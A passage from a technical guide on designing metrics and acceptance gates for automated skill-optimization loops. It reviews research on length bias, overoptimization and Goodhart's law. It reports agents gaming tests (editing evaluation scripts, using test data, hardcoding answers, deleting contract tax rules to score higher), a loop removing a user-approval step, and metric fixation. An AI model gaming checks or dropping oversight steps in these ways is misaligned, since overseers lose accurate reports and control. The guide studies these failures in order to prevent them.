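| Put what matters most first | Number of needed facts in the first 60 words | Tie-breaker | None |
| If the report needs no action, say so and stop | For these reports, the summary says so in at most 20 words | Limit | None |

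Only B meets every limit. For a report without legal or safety risk, A and D would also pass, but B would still rank first on the number of needed facts.

Nobody had written down that the summary must be true, presumably because it seemed too obvious. Without that clause, an agent could satisfy the clause on risks by having the skill warn of a data-protection breach in every summary. The instruction to leave out background doesn't need its own clause. Under a fixed limit, background takes up space that a needed fact could have used, so the metric already penalizes it.

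Reports that need no action require a separate clause. They contain no needed facts, so they add nothing to the total, and a skill could fill 120 words with anything without losing a point. The metric uses the order of facts only to break ties, because a weighted term for order could favour the wrong summary. Summary A puts four needed facts in its first 60 words, more than B does if B's are evenly spread, but B gives the manager more needed facts within the half-minute.

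The gate replaces the old version with a new one only if the new version's summaries of all 20 test reports meet every limit and together contain more needed facts than the old version's. If the totals are equal, the tie-breaker decides. If the starting skill already breaks a limit, the gate first accepts edits that reduce the number of breaches, and it compares needed facts only once no breaches remain.

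A length limit that all 20 summaries must meet is stricter than it looks, because a model's output varies from run to run. If each summary has a 2% chance of exceeding 120 words, a third of runs will include at least one that is too long, and the gate will reject good edits. Since a skill can contain scripts, the designer can add one that counts the words and makes the agent shorten any summary over the limit. The limit then holds when managers use the skill as well as during the test.

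A script can't restore a legal risk that a summary leaves out, so preventing such omissions is worth losing an occasional good edit. Even if all 20 reports contain a marked risk and the skill catches every one, the Wilson interval still includes miss rates of up to 16% on new reports.

olelehmann100kMRR warns against checks like "contains fewer than 200 words", on the grounds that the skill will pursue brevity at the expense of everything else. That is a real danger when the other checks do little to protect the content. In the metric above, a summary that is already under 120 words gains nothing by getting shorter, and it loses a point for every needed fact it drops. The same guide recommends no more than six checks, because with a longer list the skill starts to repeat the criteria back instead of improving. It also says that if a skill passes every check but its output is no better, the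 checks are at fault.

### Why rubrics can lengthen answers

A grader that looks for listed facts has less reason to favour a long text than one that decides which text is better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that such graders did not reward length. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times against the official scoring standards.

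Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Among answers to the same question, though, longer ones tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every grader.

Both results can hold if the graders give credit only for the points an answer makes. Suppose a terse writer uses 50 characters per point, a wordy writer uses 115, and each writes three answers to the same question.

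| Points made | Length, terse writer | Length, wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 230 |
| 3 | 150 | 345 |
| 5 | 250 | 575 |

The wordy writer uses more than twice as many characters as the other, but both average 3.3 points, so the extra length doesn't raise the score. Length and points still have a rank correlation of +0.72 across all six answers, because each writer needs more space to make more points.

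As in the study by Norman and colleagues, the answers came from models that differ in more than wordiness, so Lin's comparison can't rule out a length bias. No human examiner marked the answers, either.

Another of Lin's experiments is more useful for the summary skill. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, agreement between graders fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 means interchangeable), and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. In the summary metric, the list of needed facts serves as the official answer, so the designer should spend more time on that list than on wording the criteria. The graders also gave all six writers nearly the same marks for essays, with or without a rubric, so a criterion such as "well written" may do little to distinguish two versions.

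Lin's graders marked finished answers, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from its rubric scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. A grading model checked every answer against its question's rubric, and the weighted score was the reward. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those from before training, once with the rubric and once without it.

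In the run with the more accurate of two graders, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The three models that compared the answers chose the trained model's for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's for 78.4% without it.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
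| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the pattern to what the rubrics rewarded. A presence criterion rewards an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. An absence criterion requires it to leave something out, such as false statements or invented details. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a model can achieve by adding the same sentence to every answer.

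People who write rubrics probably produce this imbalance without meaning to. A doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can't list every way an answer might ramble or mislead. In the summary metric, the word limit serves as an absence criterion for every kind of excess, because background, disclaimers and repetition all count toward it.

The evidence that presence criteria caused the growth is incomplete. Answers to the same question tended to be longer when they met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but not when they met more absence criteria. Training could have increased both length and the number of presence criteria met for some other reason, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established causation. They also trained only once under each set of conditions. They suggest training again with different weights or with added criteria for faults, which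 would test the causal claim.

The judgments made without the rubric weren't neutral either. The prompt explicitly mentioned conciseness and included an instruction to mark down an answer that listed many items and got several wrong. Doctors or patients might have minded the extra length less. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the less accurate grader and 2.8 times under the more accurate one. Better grading could not remove the growth entirely because much of the problem lay in the rubrics themselves.

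These results are compatible with Lin's. A grader may not reward length itself, but it does reward making points, and a model that learns to make more points will usually use more words.

Zhao and colleagues lengthened answers without any training. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 clinical cases with three different instructions, asking for a concise but complete interpretation, simply an interpretation, or a detailed interpretation. From the concise to the detailed instruction, DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519. The rubric score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters.

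The instruction changed the content of the models' answers as well as their length, so some of the gain may reflect better answers. This is still the closest of these experiments to editing a skill, because only a line of instructions changed. If an editor added the word "detailed" to a skill, the score would rise, and a gate that checked only the score would keep the edit. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics contain many criteria for safety errors, but these penalise only dangerous content, not harmless excess.

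### When a length penalty moves the problem

If a reward for content makes answers longer, the obvious remedy is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

R − λ × tokens / 100

where R is the score from a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model four times at each level, with a different random seed each time.

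| Penalty (λ) | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia questions correct | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at the highest penalty, λ = 8, the model expressed more confidence in its answers to trivia questions while getting fewer of them right. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was correct. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused these changes. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to establish with four runs.

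Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The penalty makes one way of raising the score less effective, and training then reinforces another that the designer wasn't monitoring. They propose that expressions of doubt add words, while reward models tend to score confident answers more highly, so leaving out those expressions both reduces the penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they used one model, one reward model and one set of training questions.

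Rescoring a collection of old answers with the corrected reward won't reveal the shift towards overconfidence, because the model wrote those answers before the reward penalised length. The scores will show that the reward no longer favours length, because the correction was designed to remove that preference.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction, old answers and true quality scores for those answers. The cases differ only in the model that training starts from. After training, one model improves cleanly, and another improves but picks up a new bias. A third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the correction removes too much. Any statistic computed from the old answers has the same value in all four cases, so the designer can't use it to distinguish them, even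 knowing the true quality of every old answer.

To distinguish the cases, someone has to examine the trained model's output and measure more than its length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and correctness. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. Even a thorough check covers only the features that somebody thought to measure.

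Corrections can also go wrong when no model is being trained. In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, then used them to pick the best of several finished answers to each question. Across all the pooled answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single questions on the same benchmark, the four newest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. A gate compares summaries of the same report, so the designer should check for length bias within each report's summaries, not across the whole collection.

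The main results of both Mahmoud and Lamparth come from training a model's weights for hundreds of steps. An improvement loop can't make the model forget trivia, and it may try only about a hundred edits in a night, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over. The selection effect does carry over, because a gate that keeps whatever scores higher will keep an edit that adds content under a rubric of presence criteria, or one that removes doubts under a word limit. The problem with old outputs also carries over, because the 40-pair test of the judge uses summaries written before the loop began and can't show what summaries an edited skill will produce. A skill has the advantage that its edits are in plain language, so a reviewer can spot a line such as "avoid words like *may* and *probably*" before approving the result.

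The summary metric currently has this weakness. Suppose a report warns that costs will probably rise by 4% if the supplier raises its prices. That warning takes twelve words, and "Costs will rise by 4%" takes five. A lenient grader would find the needed fact in both, and the shorter version leaves seven words for something else. A hard limit creates at least as much pressure to save words as a penalty does.

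The designer can close this gap by defining more strictly what counts as stating a fact. Zhao and colleagues' physicians similarly wrote criteria that distinguish "suggestive of" a disease from "diagnostic of" it. For the briefing, a needed fact should count only if the summary keeps the report's degree of certainty and any condition attached to the fact, in words that a manager would understand without the report. Some summaries will then fit four needed facts instead of five. The designer should also have a script count the qualifications that survive in each new batch of summaries, but leave that number out of the score. If the needed facts in the 20 reports contain 30 qualifications and the summaries keep only six, the skill has been saving words by dropping qualifications it should have kept.

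## How repeated selection enlarges a small error in the metric

An improvement loop may apply its metric a hundred times in one night, so an error too small to matter in a single comparison can determine the final result. Some errors are systematic. If a judge scores long summaries slightly too high, it does so every time, and the summaries gradually grow longer. Other errors are random, but a gate that keeps the version with the highest of several noisy scores will often keep one that scored high by chance.

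### A judge that slightly prefers length

Suppose that the best summary for some reader is 200 words long. Let L be a summary's length in hundreds of words, and let its true value to the reader be

V = 4L − L²

In this example, a summary of L hundred words has a value of V = 4L − L². The value is 3 at 100 words, peaks at 4 at 200 words and falls to 0 at 400. An unbiased judge would give each summary a score of V. A judge with a length bias of b adds b points per hundred words, so its score is 4L − L² + bL, which is highest at L = (4 + b)/2.

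The loop starts at 100 words, and each edit adds 50.

| Length in words | True value | Score if b = 2 | Score if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| 200 | **4.00** | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| 250 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 13.75 |
| 300 | 3.00 | **9.00** | 15.00 |
| 350 | 1.75 | 8.75 | 15.75 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 8.00 | **16.00** |
| 450 | −2.25 | 6.75 | 15.75 |

With b = 2, the gate accepts four edits and rejects the fifth, so the loop settles at 300 words. The first two edits help the reader and the next two undo the benefit, so the value ends at 3, where it started, even though the score has risen from 5 to 9. With b = 4, the loop settles at 400 words and the value falls to 0.

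The judge's first two verdicts were correct, because the longer summary really was better. If the designer had tested the judge only on summaries of 100 to 200 words, the judge would have made no mistakes. The bias changes a verdict only when it is larger than the true difference between two versions, which happens once the skill is close to its best.

With a bias of b, the loop overshoots the best length by b/2 hundred words and loses b²/4 points of value. A bias of 0.5 loses only 0.06 points, but each doubling of the bias quadruples the loss. The same bias does more harm when the reader is more tolerant of extra length, because the loop adds more words before the drop in value outweighs the judge's preference for length. If value fell half as steeply on either side of the best length, a bias of 2 would lead the loop to 400 words instead of 300 and lose 2 points instead of 1.

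Testing on more reports doesn't help, since the judge adds the same bonus every time. A hard limit of 200 words would stop the loop at the best length whatever the value of b, but it would not stop drift unrelated to length.

### The best of ten equal candidates

Now suppose the score has no bias. A skill succeeds on half of its tasks, and the gate tests each candidate on 30 of them. If p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of one score is

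√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09

A skill whose true success rate is 50% will therefore often score 41% or 59%. If the editor proposes ten equally good candidates, the highest score will average 1.54 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the true rate. The log will show an improvement from 50% to 64% even though the skill is no better.

The size of this illusion depends on the number of tasks and the number of candidates.

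| Test tasks | Standard error (points) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | +5 | +14 | +23 |
| 100 | 5.0 | +3 | +8 | +13 |
| 300 | 2.9 | +2 | +4 | +7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | +1 | +2 | +4 |

These figures assume that a skill has a 50% chance of solving each task. Real scores often vary less, because a skill solves some tasks every time and others never. If only ten of the 30 tasks are uncertain, the best-scoring of ten equally good candidates appears about 8 points better than it is.

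The metric for the manager's briefing has the same problem. Its 20 test reports contain 100 needed facts. If the skill has an 80% chance of capturing each fact, independently of the others, it captures 80 on average, with a standard error of 4. The best of ten unchanged copies would capture about 86.

Luck also makes real improvements harder to find. Suppose the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 30 tasks, the top scorer of ten appears about 15 points better than the average candidate but is really only 1.4 points better. With 300 tasks, it appears 6 points better and is really 3.3 points better, so using more tasks leads to a better choice of skill even though the measured gain is smaller.

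A lucky score can also affect later rounds. If the gate keeps comparing new candidates with a lucky 64%, it will reject a candidate whose true rate of 58% would have been a real improvement. Scoring the old skill again in each round avoids this, but it gives every useless edit a new chance to pass by luck.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

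| Form | How the link breaks | Example with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that happen to raise the score | The best of ten equal candidates |
| Extremal | Optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal | More words help up to 200, then do harm |
| Causal | Changing the proxy directly doesn't change the goal | Careful writers write more, but writing more doesn't make a writer careful |
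| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the metric for its own ends | A supplier words its reports so that the summary leaves out a delay |

Error from luck is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus random noise. This error affects every imperfect metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The standard remedy is to adjust a high score towards the average, as in the calculation that reduced 15 points to 1.4.

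The length-biased judge best fits the extremal form. It may have learned that longer answers are usually better from fairly short texts, where this was roughly true. *Embedded Agency* points out that the extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. The designer should therefore test the judge on summaries much longer than any the skill now produces.

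The causal form can occur alongside it, since an instruction to write more adds words without adding judgment. The adversarial form doesn't fit the overnight loop, where the editor had no goal beyond its instructions, but the coding agent that wrote verse numbers into its program is closer to that form. Manheim and Garrabrant call a related case the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

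The distribution of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring options. A judge that is nearly always right but occasionally greatly overrates a summary can therefore be more dangerous than one that is always slightly noisy.

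### Rising scores and falling quality

Measuring this effect directly would require expensive human ratings throughout the optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

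The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), α is the initial benefit of optimizing, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors overtake that benefit. The value of a summary in the example above, 4L − L² or L(4 − L), has the same shape. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

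The distance d grows slowly with n, from about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers to 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Ten candidates therefore cover about half the distance that a thousand do, and a loop doesn't need an enormous search to reach the region where its metric fails.

Gao and colleagues point out that random noise alone could not have produced the fall. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. A systematic error, however, can make the result worse than it was before. In other experiments, the researchers saw optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

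Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the over-optimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not capture errors in the human ratings. The experiment was also limited to language models from the GPT-3 series. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training that uses no separate reward model.

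An improvement loop rewrites instructions without changing the model, but this does not generally protect against errors in the metric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a system: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. If the scorer rewards length, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordier outputs, and prompt optimization adds an instruction to elaborate.

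Wahi illustrates the comparison with a model that has only five possible outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of the outputs. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31. Picking the highest-scoring of eight outputs raises it to 0.68. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 raises the average score to 0.95 but lowers the average true value to 0.29, which is worse than not selecting at all. A designer who checked the scorer on 40 random outputs would have an 82% chance of missing output e, which a long enough search is almost certain to find.

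The true value doesn't always rise before it falls. In a second version of the example, the scorer overrates the most common output, and the true value falls from the start. A restricted method that Wahi uses as a stand-in for prompt editing also does badly here, ending with a true value of 0.04 and a score of 0.87. Wahi warns that limiting the number of edits doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, because a single line can change it a great deal.

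Wahi also describes a production system in which one prompt edit raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Skills optimized against reliable checks

When the score is reliable, a similar loop can work well. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with controls adapted from neural network training. One model performs a batch of tasks with the current skill. A second model reads the logs and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. By default, each new version includes at most four of these changes, and this limit decreases over time.

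The gate then tests the new version on separate tasks and keeps it only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. The editor receives a record of rejected changes so that it doesn't repeat them. After each pass through the training tasks, the editor compares the results from before and after the pass and writes down longer-term lessons. The final results come from a third set of tasks that the loop never uses.

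Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, including spreadsheet editing, document questions and mathematics. With GPT-5.5, the average score was 58.8 without a skill, 73.7 with skills written by human experts and 82.3 with optimized skills. Each final skill came from one to four accepted updates. A single update raised the mathematics score by 29.3 points, and gains this large are hard to attribute to luck.

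These benchmarks have known answers, so padding an answer shouldn't raise its score. But even a reliable check can reward something the user didn't ask for. With the optimized spreadsheet skill, the agent writes fixed values into cells even when the request mentions a formula, because the benchmark checks the values. A user who wanted a formula would get a number that doesn't update when the data change. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a blog post about the method, recommends it only where an automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier exists, and a manager's judgment of a summary is neither.

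The gate on separate tasks seems to matter more than much of the other machinery. In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) removed most of the controls but kept the gate, and their simpler version beat the full method on all six benchmarks when averaged across models. When they tried a single round of edits with no gate, it beat the full method on mathematics and document questions but made the skill worse than before on spreadsheets. They argue that the test tasks must be independent of the training tasks and numerous enough, since the error in the score shrinks only with the square root of their number.

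### When the gains disappear on new tasks

A later study found much less benefit when the starting skill was already good. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, ran SkillOpt and two other optimizers, GEPA and SkillAdam, with two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. The three benchmarks consisted of long tasks in a computer terminal, customer service and business workflows. Every run began with the same hand-written skill, which instructs the agent to check its work before saying it has finished.

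Two of the 18 runs returned the original skill, and the other 16 produced a new one. On new tasks, the agent's success rate was on average 0.1 points higher with the new skills than with the original. It also read about 16% more input tokens. Yet during optimization with DeepSeek, SkillOpt and GEPA had reported gains of 3 to 17 points.

Zhou and colleagues use a test they call BiPA's selection replay to find out how much of the measured gain could be due to luck. They first use the original skill's runs to estimate its chance of solving each task. They then simulate a run of the optimizer in which every candidate is a copy of the original, so the scores differ only by chance. They apply the optimizer's rule for keeping candidates and record the resulting gain. After 100,000 simulated runs, they count how many produced a gain at least as large as the gain from the actual run.

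For the nine DeepSeek runs, the share was between 25% and 94%. Gains of this size are therefore no evidence that the edits helped, although they don't prove that the edits did nothing. The gate used only 30 tasks, and only nine on the terminal benchmark.

Part of the apparent improvement came from a low starting score. The original skill had several scores on the gate's tasks, and each SkillOpt and GEPA run with DeepSeek happened to start from the lowest. When the researchers drew the starting score at random, luck could no longer easily explain the gains on the customer-service benchmark, with probabilities of 2% to 17%. The edits may have helped on those tasks, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones.

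The large gains reported for SkillOpt may be partly due to weak starting skills. Zhou and colleagues also started some runs from a skill whose only instruction was "Solve the task." In those runs, SkillOpt raised GPT-6-Luna's success rate on business workflows from 25.0% to 43.3%, and GEPA raised it to 44.4%. Runs that started from the hand-written skill reached about the same level, at 42.8% with SkillOpt and 41.4% with GEPA. An optimizer can replace much of the work of writing a decent skill but may add little to one that already exists. The comparison with SkillOpt's originally reported gains isn't exact, because the tasks were different and Zhou and colleagues mostly ran SkillOpt for one pass through the training tasks instead of its usual four.

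Of the 97 edits for which the researchers could compare a scored candidate with its parent, 91 made the skill longer. This figure measures only the length of the skill itself, so it doesn't show that optimized skills produce longer summaries.

The skills grew because the editors nearly always added rules. Of the 337 rules in the nine DeepSeek skills, 52% were instructions to check something again, and none were instructions to read less. The gate accepted or rejected edits based only on success, so it did not counter this growth. Kept and rejected edits raised input tokens by similar amounts. Even a gate that accepts edits at random will lengthen a skill if the editor proposes only additions. The overnight summary loop had the same imbalance, since every edit added an instruction to include something more.

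The added checks increased input tokens mainly by making the agent take extra turns, each of which sends the model the whole conversation again. In the DeepSeek runs, extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase and the text of the skill for 21%. Penalising an edit for its length would therefore miss most of the increase.

Searching through more candidates can still improve a skill. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of candidates per skill from one to eight on tasks with automatic checks, and the pass rate rose from 47.5% to 82.5%. They ran this test only on tasks where optimization had already helped substantially, so a designer should expect a smaller gain. Their method also uses an independent reviewer to reject any candidate whose gain can only be luck, for example because the agent never loaded the skill.

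### How many tests, how many rounds and when to stop

The simplest way to measure luck is to run the unedited skill several times before the loop starts. In the summary example, the number of needed facts found would typically range from 74 to 86 across ten runs on the same 20 reports, so a score of 84 from a new version is no evidence of improvement. If the designer plans to try ten candidates, the winner should score higher than the best of ten runs of the unedited skill.

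The number of test tasks needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If two skills each attempt n tasks with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n), or 13 points for 30 tasks. The designer needs 200 tasks for a 10-point gain to be twice the standard error, and 800 for a 5-point gain. Fewer are enough if most outcomes are nearly certain and both skills attempt the same tasks. A designer who can run only 30 tasks should try a few substantial edits rather than dozens of small ones, because 30 tasks are too few to detect a small edit's benefit.

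The gate's rule also affects how often it accepts candidates that are no better. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a gate that accepted any higher score let through 24% to 41% of unchanged candidates. Requiring a margin that chance rarely produces cut this to about 3%, but on the two benchmarks with 30 test tasks, the gate then rejected about four in five candidates that truly solved two more tasks. Requiring a second win in a separate run was a better compromise, accepting 6% to 17% of unchanged candidates and 55% to 94% of real improvements.

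Adding up three runs and accepting any higher total was worse than using one run, because it let through 34% to 45% of unchanged candidates. When the totals don't tie, an unchanged copy beats the original about half the time, and ties become rarer as the totals grow. Extra runs prevent this error only if the gate also requires a minimum margin or repeated wins.

Even a good acceptance rule lets through more useless edits over more rounds. Over 20 rounds of edits that make no difference, the repeated-win rule would accept between one and three, and the single-win rule between five and eight. Trying 100 candidates instead of ten also requires about 2.7 times as many test tasks to keep the false improvement from chance the same size. When two versions score too closely to separate, Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing the cheaper one, provided the difference in cost is larger than chance would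 explain. They would also let the editor delete and merge rules.

Many loops stop when the score stops rising, but by then a biased metric may have made the summaries too long. In the example with b = 2, the reader is best served at 200 words, but the score keeps rising until 300. After every two or three accepted edits, the designer should check the summaries with a test the gate doesn't use, such as having managers read some for half a minute and answer questions about them. The loop should stop once results on this test no longer improve by more than chance would explain, and the designer should go back to the version that did best on it.

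If the score has risen but the managers do no better, the designer can apply the same metric to new reports. A gain from luck, or from fitting the old reports too closely, will mostly disappear, and more test reports would help. If the gain came from the judge's bias, it will remain, and the designer has to correct the metric.

The designer should also repeat the padding test of the judge during the loop, using the summaries the skill now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that regularly retraining the proxy on fresh human comparisons raises final quality, provided the proxy's errors behave the same way in every round. A check that has helped decide when to stop is no longer a held-back test, so the designer needs to set aside another group of reports for the final decision.

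## Inspecting the improved skill and deciding whether to accept it

When the loop ends, the designer has an edited skill, a log of scores and a new set of summaries. The designer can accept the new skill, keep some of its edits or go back to the old version. A higher score isn't enough reason to accept an edit, because an edit can raise the score by removing something that no test covers. Langfuse's experiment is the best-documented example, because the company published its skill before and after the loop, the scoring formula, and its reasons for rejecting some of the edits.

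### Fourteen experiments on one skill

Langfuse makes software that stores and tracks the prompts used in AI applications. The skill tells a coding agent how to find prompts written directly into a program, copy them to Langfuse, and change the program so that it fetches them from there. Lotte describes six test codebases, from a chatbot with a single prompt to a program with 12 prompts in nine files. In each experiment, an agent used the skill on all six, and a script computed

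score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × efficiency

Correctness came from checks on the code, such as whether the original prompts were gone and the copies had the right content. Completeness was the share of expected prompts that the agent moved, and efficiency depended on how few turns it took. Over 14 experiments, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824, but several of the edits would have made the skill worse for Langfuse's users.

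| Edit | Why it suited the tests | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the step in which the user approves the plan | Nobody was there to approve it | The chance to review changes to their own code |
| Send raw web requests instead of using Langfuse's Python library | The library wouldn't install in the test environment | A cleaner method with fewer errors |
| Stop fetching the current documentation | Fewer turns | Correct instructions after Langfuse's interface changes |
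| Delete the sections on shared prompt text and on linking prompts to usage records | No test codebase needed them | Help with features they use |

Removing the approval step produced the largest single gain. The original skill told the agent to present a plan and wait for approval, so in the tests it never moved from planning to editing. After the step was removed, correctness on three of the six codebases rose from 0 to 1. If the script weighted all six equally, this added 0.25 to the score, about half of the total rise.

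Lotte partly blames the test setup. The approval step failed only because the tests had no user, and the Python library failed only because they had no working installation of it. Krentsel and colleagues call this a model gap. The documentation edit exploited the formula itself, which rewarded saving turns but not staying correct after the next software update.

Other edits were real improvements, which help users for the same reason they helped in the tests. Langfuse marks variables with double curly braces and treats single braces as ordinary text. The original skill mentioned this in one row of a table, and agents kept getting it wrong. The loop moved the warning into the main instructions and later put it in bold, and the score rose each time. Another edit told the agent to list every prompt, with six details about each, before changing any code. Results on the codebase with 12 prompts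 had been erratic, but after this edit they stayed above 0.88.

Langfuse kept some of the changes and discarded the rest. Lotte says the company would do it again, because the loop tested the skill far more thoroughly than its staff would have. But Lotte gives no score for the version Langfuse accepted, so it isn't clear how well the useful edits work without the harmful ones.

### Stopping cheats doesn't correct the metric

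A better test setup can prevent some of these problems. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve on the best published models for scientific benchmarks. In a pilot study, they found severe gaming on 5 of 12 tasks. The agent reported results from only a favourable part of the test data, used the test data to choose its settings, changed the evaluation script, or wrote the final answers directly into its output.

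The researchers then repaired the benchmarks, hid the test data, and had one separate agent compute the final scores and another audit the logs. The auditors flagged no runs in the main experiment, which covered four agents and 20 benchmarks. Auditors from three model families caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so careless auditing probably doesn't explain the clean result.

These measures stop an agent from claiming a score it didn't earn, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running improvement loops on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part sorted millions of books into nested clusters, and its score measured how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent couldn't change the evaluator, but it raised the score by making the clusters smaller,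 until those at the deepest levels held a single book each and the hierarchy was useless.

Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation, because the agent optimized the metric without ever evaluating whether it was the right one. They tried showing the agent several metrics instead of one, explaining in its instructions why each metric mattered, and having a person check the results between runs. These remedies helped the researchers notice and limit the gaming, but the agent still never evaluated the metric itself. The researchers conclude that such a system can't run entirely without people.

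They also report that none of the 15 runs met all three targets, for similarity, consistent genres and cluster size. This is weaker evidence against the agent, because they concluded that the targets conflict. A person then designed a processing step outside the model, which the agent could not have added. Despite these problems, the researchers estimate that the loops saved about eight weeks of engineering work.

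Wrong answers in the test data can do as much damage as a wrong formula. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a loop that revised a prompt for checking contracts. Because of a software bug, the test data listed an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the scorer counted this as a mistake, so the editor deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise the score.

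The summary loop could make the same error if whoever marks the needed facts overlooks the legal risks in the test reports. An instruction to mention such risks would then make the summaries longer without adding any marked facts, so removing it would raise the score.

### Warning signs in the log

The designer can start by plotting output length against score for every version that the gate kept. In the original overnight loop, the score would have risen as the summaries grew from 120 words to 1,200. With a 120-word limit, length can barely change, so the designer also needs to plot other quantities. Suppose the log shows the following.

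| Version | Needed facts (of 100) | Words per summary | Abbreviations per summary | Words in the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 104 | 1 | 600 |
| After edit 1 | 84 | 117 | 1 | 680 |
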